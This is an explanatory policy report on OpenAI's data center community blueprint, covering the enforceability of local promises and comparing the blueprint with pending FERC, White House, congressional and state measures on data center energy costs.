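A pledge is usually not a contract because nobody gives the company anything in exchange for it. Under a rule called promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a promise anyway if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, made this argument against General Motors, which had received tax abatements for its Willow Run factory and then decided to move the work to Texas. In 1993 a trial judge ordered GM to keep production in the township, but the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the order within months. It held that GM's statements about jobs expressed hopes and expectations and were not a promise.

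OpenAI's language on jobs in Ohio has the same weakness, since OpenAI states only what the project "is expected to create." It is firmer about Georgia, where it says residents' electricity rates "will not go up" because of Project Camellia. But a resident who sued would have to prove that the project caused a rate increase, probably without seeing the power contract.

A development agreement avoids most of these problems because each side gives something up. Pike County would waive taxes in return for payments, so it could sue if SB Energy stopped paying. Residents usually couldn't, because courts generally presume that a government contract gives members of the public no right to sue unless its text clearly grants one. Enforcement is therefore up to officials who may have campaigned on the project or come to depend on its revenue.

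Community benefits agreements give that right to private groups, which can be more willing to use it but must be independent and have money for lawyers. In 2005 the developer of Atlantic Yards, a large project in Brooklyn, signed an agreement with eight community groups, some of which it also funded. The agreement called for an independent monitor, but the developer never hired one.

A commission order is the strongest protection for electricity bills, but it covers little else. It also works indirectly, because the commission regulates the utility. Its main remedy is to make the utility's shareholders absorb a cost, which gives the utility a reason to collect from the data center. Georgia's August agreement is weaker than an order because it is a letter between the utility and the commission's staff, and a later commission could interpret it in Georgia Power's favor. Georgia Conservation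 Voters praised the deal but warned that it needs a commission majority willing to enforce it.

A sale can weaken even a good contract. Pike County's proposal covers SB Energy's "successors and assigns" and its tenants, which would include OpenAI, but defining the term that way can't bind a company that never signed. The county could solve this by having OpenAI sign for its own promises, requiring any buyer to take over the agreement in writing, and recording the obligations against the land. Effingham County may get some control through its tax break. To grant it, the development authority has to take back legal title to the site, so a future buyer would probably need the authority's cooperation to keep the discount.

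The owner might also sell the company that holds the site. Effingham's memorandum is with Octans GA LLC, a Delaware affiliate of OpenAI. If OpenAI sold Octans, Octans would still owe everything it had promised, but it might have few assets besides the campus. Either collateral or a guarantee from OpenAI that survives a sale would protect the county.

The promises still need to be specific enough for a court to apply. A judge could easily enforce a fixed share of work hours for county residents, with a set payment for each hour missed, but would have almost no way to measure compliance with "prioritize local workers." The $80 million in Georgia could become binding with a payment schedule, a named recipient and OpenAI's signature. Both promised compacts could include such terms, and OpenAI's yearly reports in Ohio and independent audits in Georgia would then provide evidence of whether it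 had met them.

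## How the blueprint compares with pending US policy on data center energy costs

A local compact covers one site, but electricity costs spread across regions. Federal regulators, Congress and the states were already working on policies to address those costs when OpenAI published its blueprint. Many of their proposals overlap with OpenAI's, but the strictest would keep data centers off the grid or stop their construction.

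### What is pending in December 2026

| Measure | Latest major step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's orders on connecting large customers | Grid operators filed new rules on November 16, 2026 | FERC is reviewing the filings |
| Energy Department's proposal for a national rule | The department sent it to FERC on October 23, 2025 | FERC issued regional orders instead but left the case open |
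| PJM's plan for data centers without new generation | FERC rejected most of it in October 2026 | PJM needs another approach |
| White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Seven companies signed it on March 4, 2026 | In effect, but voluntary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill to move data centers off the grid | The senators introduced it in February 2026 | Expires on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it |
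| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill to pause construction | The sponsors announced it in March 2026 | Expires on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it |

Deutscher notes that Democrats won both houses on a campaign that backed curbs on data center construction. They have not yet turned this general position into a bill. The new majority can't introduce legislation until January 3, and President Trump could veto anything it passes, so FERC and the state commissions will probably set binding terms first.

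### FERC's orders on large customers

In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to write a national rule for connecting customers of 20 MW or more. Under his proposal, a large customer would pay for all the transmission upgrades that its connection requires, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The proposal raised questions about FERC's authority because FERC had historically left these connections to the states.

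FERC took a narrower approach on June 18, 2026, when it gave the six regional grid operators it regulates 60 days to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. It said a single national solution would be less efficient because the regions have different markets and some have already adapted more than others. In *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported that FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

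FERC's orders come closest to OpenAI's request for financial assurance where they deal with capacity that a customer requests but doesn't use. A grid operator can make a new power plant pay for network upgrades long before it opens, but it has no simple way to charge a data center, because data centers are usually retail customers of the local utility and may have no contract with the operator. In several of the orders, FERC suggested a standard cost recovery agreement based on the megawatts the customer requested.

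Such an agreement would work much like a minimum demand charge set at 100 percent of the requested capacity. The utility would subtract the customer's payments from what it collects from other customers, so it couldn't recover the same cost twice.

FERC also told the operators to consider new services for customers that can limit their use of the grid, which supports OpenAI's request for easier flexible connections. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, already has such a service. Foley & Lardner describe it as a non-firm service that a large customer can use for up to seven years. A campus could start work under it while the utility builds the lines for a permanent connection.

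The operators could ask to pause their cases for up to 90 days beyond the original 60, which explains why the main filings arrived in mid-November. PJM proposed to study new large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This could help when a plant and a campus want to connect near each other, because engineers who study the campus alone may conclude that it needs a new line to bring in distant power, even though the nearby plant would make that line unnecessary. Other operators focused on flexible demand, cost transparency and rules for customers that bring their own capacity. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, called the changes sweeping and noted how much the plans differ.

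The orders apply to OpenAI's sites in Ohio, Michigan and Wisconsin, but not in Georgia, which has no regional grid operator, or in most of Texas, which is outside FERC's authority. They also protect existing deals and some that companies are still negotiating. The blueprint could cover the places the orders don't, because every state has a commission that could adopt OpenAI's recommendations.

Consumer advocates from five states raised a more basic objection, that the PJM order fails to address how the region divides the cost of network upgrades, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*. Under the order, as under the December permitting law, a campus can pay its full assigned share and still leave other customers with costs it caused. OpenAI's recommendation has the same weakness unless a state defines which costs a campus creates.

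### Who should supply the new power in PJM

A large campus can raise the price of capacity for everyone on the PJM grid even if it pays its own bill. In January 2026 the White House and several governors in the region urged PJM to buy power from new plants under 15-year contracts and to charge the cost to data centers that had not arranged their own supply. PJM also developed a plan to cut power during shortages to large customers that lack matching new generation.

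FERC rejected most of the plan for these cuts in October, saying that it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The decision makes it harder for PJM to protect other customers by treating campuses that bring new supply differently from those that don't. It also leaves more of that protection to the states, which have clearer authority over retail customers.

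The Energy Department wants PJM to track which customers caused which investments. In a rare filing at FERC, it argued that continuously tracking whether projects open, shrink or are cancelled "can help assign costs for new generation to the customers responsible" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Suppose PJM signs a 15-year contract for a plant because three campuses plan to open, and one of them then cancels. PJM could charge the cancelled project for its share if it had good records and somebody had collected collateral from the project. Without good records, the cost would probably fall on all customers.

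Timing matters as much as the contract, because a requirement to bring new power protects other customers only if the power arrives with the campus or the campus reduces its demand in the meantime. For example, a 1,000 MW campus might open in 2028, four years before the power plant built to serve it. If the campus raised PJM's capacity price by $10 per megawatt-day, the region's other customers would pay about $500 million more each year, or $2 billion before the plant opened.

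A state that adopted the blueprint could address this by counting the higher capacity price among the "additional costs" a campus creates, or by making new supply a condition of service. OpenAI's reported recommendations don't explicitly ask for either, and a developer would argue that they require neither.

### The White House pledge and the bills in Congress

In the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, OpenAI has already promised the White House more on power supply than its blueprint asks states to require. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI also signed the pledge. The companies promised to build, bring or buy the new power generation their data centers need and to pay for the related grid upgrades. They also agreed to negotiate separate electricity rates and to pay for the power and equipment set aside for them, even if they don't use it. No agency can fine a company that breaks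 the pledge.

The blueprint would make some of these promises enforceable. A state commission could require financial assurance from every developer, including those that did not go to the White House. But Deutscher notes that OpenAI proposed turning only some of its commitments into law. The reported recommendations leave out the promise of new power generation, which matters most in PJM, where a supply shortage accounts for much of the cost.

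The Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers (GRID) Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), would go much further. It would require new data centers to use power sources separate from the grid and give existing ones ten years to switch. A campus with its own isolated power supply couldn't raise capacity prices or leave other customers paying for an unused substation.

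The bill would conflict with several of OpenAI's plans. Georgia Power is to serve the Effingham campus under a 25-year contract, and the power plants for the Ohio campus will connect to PJM. OpenAI would also lose the benefit of flexible connections, which let campuses connect to the grid sooner, because its campuses would have no grid connection.

Moving data centers off the grid could also shift costs from households' electricity bills to their gas bills. Developers had proposed more than 115 GW of off-grid gas plants by October 2026. If they built all of them and ran them at full load, even efficient plants would burn about 19 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly a fifth of current US consumption. That would probably raise the price of gas, which heats about half of American homes. An off-grid campus also needs spare generators because it can't draw power from other plants when one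 of its own fails, so the country would need more generators than it would with a shared grid.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. The pause has no fixed end and could last years, since Congress often takes that long to agree on smaller matters. Opponents of data centers could also prolong it by blocking the safeguards.

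| Measure | Who pays for connection | Who pays for new generation | Wider price effects | Own power required | Construction pause | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Developer | Depends on how a state defines additional costs | Same | No | No | Mainly state commissions |
| FERC's orders | Large customer, under terms that vary by region | Not settled by the orders | Not directly addressed | No | No | FERC |
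| White House pledge | Signatory company | Signatory company | Reduced if new supply arrives in time | In effect, but companies may buy it | No | Nobody |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Little or no grid connection to pay for | Data center | Mostly avoided for electricity, but not for gas | Yes, off the grid | No | Federal government |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | Left to later safeguards | Left to later safeguards | Left to later safeguards | Left to later safeguards | Yes | Federal government |

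On connection costs, OpenAI asks for roughly what FERC and the White House already want. The blueprint adds the most on secrecy, water, noise and tax incentives, since FERC's orders and the White House pledge focus mainly on power. It is weakest on new power generation, though OpenAI could close most of that gap by asking states to enforce the promise it signed in March.

### What the states are considering

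States can protect other customers by passing a law or by bringing a case before the utility commission. A white paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) reviews both methods and proposes a way to classify them. A commission can write detailed terms for one utility and revise them when conditions change, but new commissioners can also weaken them. A law takes longer to pass but is harder to undo.

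In March 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas proposed standards for connecting large customers that included a non-refundable fee. In September it removed the fee and gave projects more time to reach the milestones for receiving power, according to DiGangi (2026) in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*. Longer deadlines help serious developers whose transformers arrive late, but they also let speculative projects hold a place for longer. Ohio's experience suggests that even a modest payment discourages such projects, so dropping the fee may lead to more of them.

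OpenAI was already trying to influence Texas policy in August, when it responded to Governor Greg Abbott's standards for data centers. It said the standards "largely reflect practices already embedded" in its projects, and promised that the infrastructure costs of projects it develops would not shift onto residential or small-business customers. That promise doesn't cover factories, hospitals or other large customers, whereas the blueprint calls for financial assurance that protects all customers on the grid other than the data center.

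Texas voters then elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had vowed a data center freeze, Fortune reported. A governor can't cancel every private construction project, so she will probably need legislation for a general freeze. The legislature meets in January and will also have the state's expensive sales tax exemption to consider. OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Abilene, and the company has told Texas that it wants to keep growing there. A freeze would affect OpenAI far more than the rules in its blueprint would.

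In June, Inside Climate News described a North Carolina bill to protect ratepayers as slowing data center development while giving incentives for fossil fuels. A state that adopts OpenAI's cost rules could also offer such incentives, because the rules determine who pays for a power plant, not which fuel it burns. In New Mexico, home to another Stargate site, the Public Regulation Commission updated its survey of large-load policy in August, which gives the state a basis for writing its own rules.

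The stricter proposals from consumer groups would make a state investigate costs before deciding who should pay. The AI Now Institute wants developers to fund independent studies that examine, among other things, whether shortages caused by data centers make other energy projects more expensive. For example, if campuses buy most of the available transformers, a utility may pay more to replace one that serves a neighborhood. A large-load tariff wouldn't charge the campus for that increase. The increase would be hard to measure accurately, but a study could at least show whether it is large enough to matter.

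### Moratoriums

A moratorium is a pause on accepting applications, issuing permits or starting construction. Local governments usually adopt one for six months or a year so they can rewrite their zoning codes. Its scope depends on its wording. A pause on new applications, for example, doesn't stop projects whose applications have already been filed.

Several states have considered statewide pauses on new data centers. New York lawmakers proposed a three-year halt to permits for large data centers, and legislators in Georgia, Maryland, Oklahoma, Vermont and Virginia introduced their own moratorium bills in early 2026. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers declined to exempt a project at a former paper mill. This is a common difficulty, because a state that is wary of data centers in general may still want one in a town that has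 lost its main employer.

Local pauses are easier to adopt. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data center applications for a year after residents objected to a project whose operator the developer wouldn't name. Effingham County's commissioners are due to consider a pause in January.

OpenAI's reported recommendations don't include a pause of any length, which creates a practical problem for a state that wants to adopt them. Legislators might need a year to pass a law, and a commission another year to write the tariff. In the meantime, developers could sign contracts under the old terms, as they did for more than 12,000 MW in Ohio. A state could prevent this by pausing new contracts until the tariff is ready, or by announcing a date after which new contracts will fall under the new terms. The second method would do less harm to developers that are willing to accept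 those terms.

### The ballot measures of November 3

Voters in ten states backed restrictions on data centers or rejected pro-development proposals in 40 of 41 local measures, according to a Ballotpedia count that Sataua cites. Capital B (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents there and elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

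Residents voted against data centers in some places by approving a new limit, and in others by rejecting a proposal that would have helped a developer. The legal effect of these votes varies by state. A measure may change local law directly or only advise the officials who make the decision, and courts in some states don't let voters change zoning by ballot. Even a binding measure may come too late to stop a project that already has a valid permit.

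In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, the site of a Stargate data center, voted to require public approval before the city creates large districts that use future property tax revenue to pay for development. The requirement gives residents more control over later incentives, but it didn't undo the agreement for the Stargate project.

The results are lopsided enough to worry any developer. They are evidence that organized opponents can win once they get a measure on the ballot, but they don't measure national opinion. Local measures usually reach the ballot because a project has angered residents or opponents have collected enough signatures. Places that welcome data centers, or have never heard from a developer, had no reason to hold a vote. The 41 places are also a tiny share of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships.

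According to Sataua, Lehane's LinkedIn post acknowledged that opposition to data centers also reflects worries about the cost of living, the power of large companies and towns' loss of say over what happens to them. Of these concerns, the blueprint does the most to address affordability. Its reporting rules would help communities use whatever control they already have, but its recommendations wouldn't give residents a vote on a campus.

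### Which bills OpenAI supports, and whether federal law would override the states

OpenAI's reported recommendations don't endorse or oppose any pending bill. OpenAI can therefore support the principle that developers should pay the costs they create without saying whether a 15-year contract is long enough or whether a campus must supply its own power, details that largely determine what a developer pays. A legislator would learn more from OpenAI's position on a specific bill, and a utility commissioner from its filings in a rate case.

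OpenAI has been more definite about the Energy Department's proposal. Four days after Wright sent it to FERC, OpenAI told the White House that it was pleased to see the department streamline "state-by-state processes", which it called one of the biggest barriers to building energy infrastructure for AI. In November 2026 it asked states to adopt new rules. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants states to decide who pays and federal regulators to speed up connections, but they would conflict if a state used its control over connections to enforce the payment rules.

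The accounts of the blueprint include no request for federal law to override state rules on data centers. OpenAI does want federal law to override state rules on frontier AI safety, and a broadly written law could affect both. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a federal framework that would override many state AI laws, but he told his advisers not to propose overriding state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Congress doesn't have to follow that instruction, so a state that relies on its own cost rules should look for an explicit exemption in any federal AI bill.

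### How other companies' pledges compare

Microsoft made its pledge in January 2026, a week before OpenAI announced Stargate Community. It promised to pay utility rates high enough to cover its power costs and to invest in replenishing water, Ramesh reported for the American Bazaar. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that many details of both companies' plans weren't yet clear. Semafor's *OpenAI vows not to increase consumers’ energy prices* (2026) described OpenAI's pledge as covering residents near its sites. In PJM, however, a campus in Ohio can affect the capacity price that a household in New Jersey pays.

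Microsoft promised more than OpenAI on local taxes. It said it would not ask local governments to reduce its property taxes, while OpenAI negotiated a 50 percent discount in Effingham County. Under the blueprint, a county could still grant such a discount if it published the terms and attached commitments. If Microsoft keeps its promise, a county that hosts one of its data centers will have no discount to claw back.

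Anthropic's pledge in February covers a cost that OpenAI's leaves unclear. It promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and to bring new generation online to match their demand. Anthropic said that until that generation is online, it would work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices for consumers, and cover the increase. It was still exploring what to do about the capacity it leases in existing data centers.

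Keeping this promise could be very expensive. If a 1,000 MW campus raised PJM's capacity price by $10 per megawatt-day, covering the increase for everyone else would cost more than four times what the campus pays for its own capacity. But when the price is already at PJM's cap, an expert might conclude that the company owes nothing because the campus can't push it any higher, even though other customers have a less reliable grid.

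Google's November pledge applies to one planned data center in Wyoming. It is narrower than the other companies' promises but easier to check, because a state regulator can compare one electricity contract with one set of upgrades. None of these pledges has the force of a tariff, but they are evidence of what large companies can afford, and a commission could base its own rules on the strictest term from each.

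### Why a company would ask for rules on its own industry

A company that pays its full costs can be at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. A common rule removes that disadvantage and makes the company's promise easier to keep. This is the more favorable explanation for the blueprint, and it is somewhat persuasive because counties compete for investment. A developer that refuses to provide collateral may always find a county that doesn't require it.

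Some rules put a developer at a greater disadvantage than others when its rivals don't follow them. Suppose grid equipment for a 1,000 MW campus costs $60 million a year. The campus costs $40 billion, or $8 billion a year over five years, so a rival that avoids the grid charge saves less than 1 percent of the annual cost. Few developers would choose a site for that reason alone. Disclosure rules can matter more, because if one developer waits 90 days for residents to study its plans while another builds in secret, the second may get the available grid capacity. OpenAI therefore has a stronger case for common rules on disclosure than on electricity costs.

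A less favorable explanation is that OpenAI wants modest rules to head off strict ones. Before the election, VandeHei and Allen reported that the company hoped to stem opposition to data centers. The blueprint's proposals largely match what OpenAI says it already does, and they leave out the measures that would restrict it most, such as construction pauses and requirements for new power generation. If a state legislature adopts the blueprint, members who want a moratorium may struggle to persuade colleagues that the problem still needs attention.

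Rules can also hurt some competitors more than others. A collateral rule with exemptions like AEP Ohio's would probably spare Google and Microsoft, but OpenAI has weaker finances and might have to post collateral. This makes it less likely that OpenAI supports financial assurance mainly to hurt its largest rivals, though smaller AI companies would have reason to worry.

OpenAI's choice of recommendations fits the defensive explanation better, at least on energy. A company concerned mainly about being undercut would want its costliest promises to bind everyone, but OpenAI left its promise of new power generation out of the recommendations. Its motive doesn't make the rules bad, though. A state can adopt the useful ones as a minimum and keep working on the rest, but it should reject any bill that would make it give up its power to do more in exchange for them.

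### Reactions to the blueprint

Early coverage connected OpenAI's proposals with the election, as in the headline of Combs (2026), *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*.

Most of the groups the rules would affect had taken positions on these subjects before November. The five states' consumer advocates want a clear answer on who pays for network upgrades, and the AI Now Institute wants studies of costs that a tariff doesn't capture. In a commission hearing, both could cite OpenAI's support for cost recovery, then ask why recovery should stop at the cost of connecting the campus. Georgia Watch showed the same concern with details when it complained about the "ifs" in OpenAI's Georgia power agreement.

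Utilities have mixed interests. Collateral protects them when a developer goes bankrupt, and they earn a return on the equipment they build for new campuses. They have less reason to welcome a rule like Georgia's, which makes shareholders absorb lost revenue if a data center leaves early. Flexible connections could also reduce how much they get to build. A utility might therefore support OpenAI's request for financial assurance but resist its request for faster flexible connections.

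Building trades unions have generally supported data centers because the projects employ many electricians and pipefitters. OpenAI's training proposal should appeal to them, but they would gain more from a binding agreement on wages and apprenticeships than from a hiring forecast. A moratorium would threaten their members' work, which makes the unions likely allies for OpenAI in a state legislature.

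Effingham commissioner Roger Burdette wanted clearer assurances before he voted on OpenAI's site plan. Standard reporting rules would give officials like him better information but no new authority to refuse. Officials in a county that badly wants the tax revenue may even prefer fewer conditions, because they fear the developer will choose a neighboring state.

In December 2025 more than 230 environmental and community groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on data centers, which OpenAI is not offering. Lower electricity costs and quieter fans might persuade some of the groups' supporters to accept a campus, but won't satisfy people who object to the gas plants that supply it or to AI itself.
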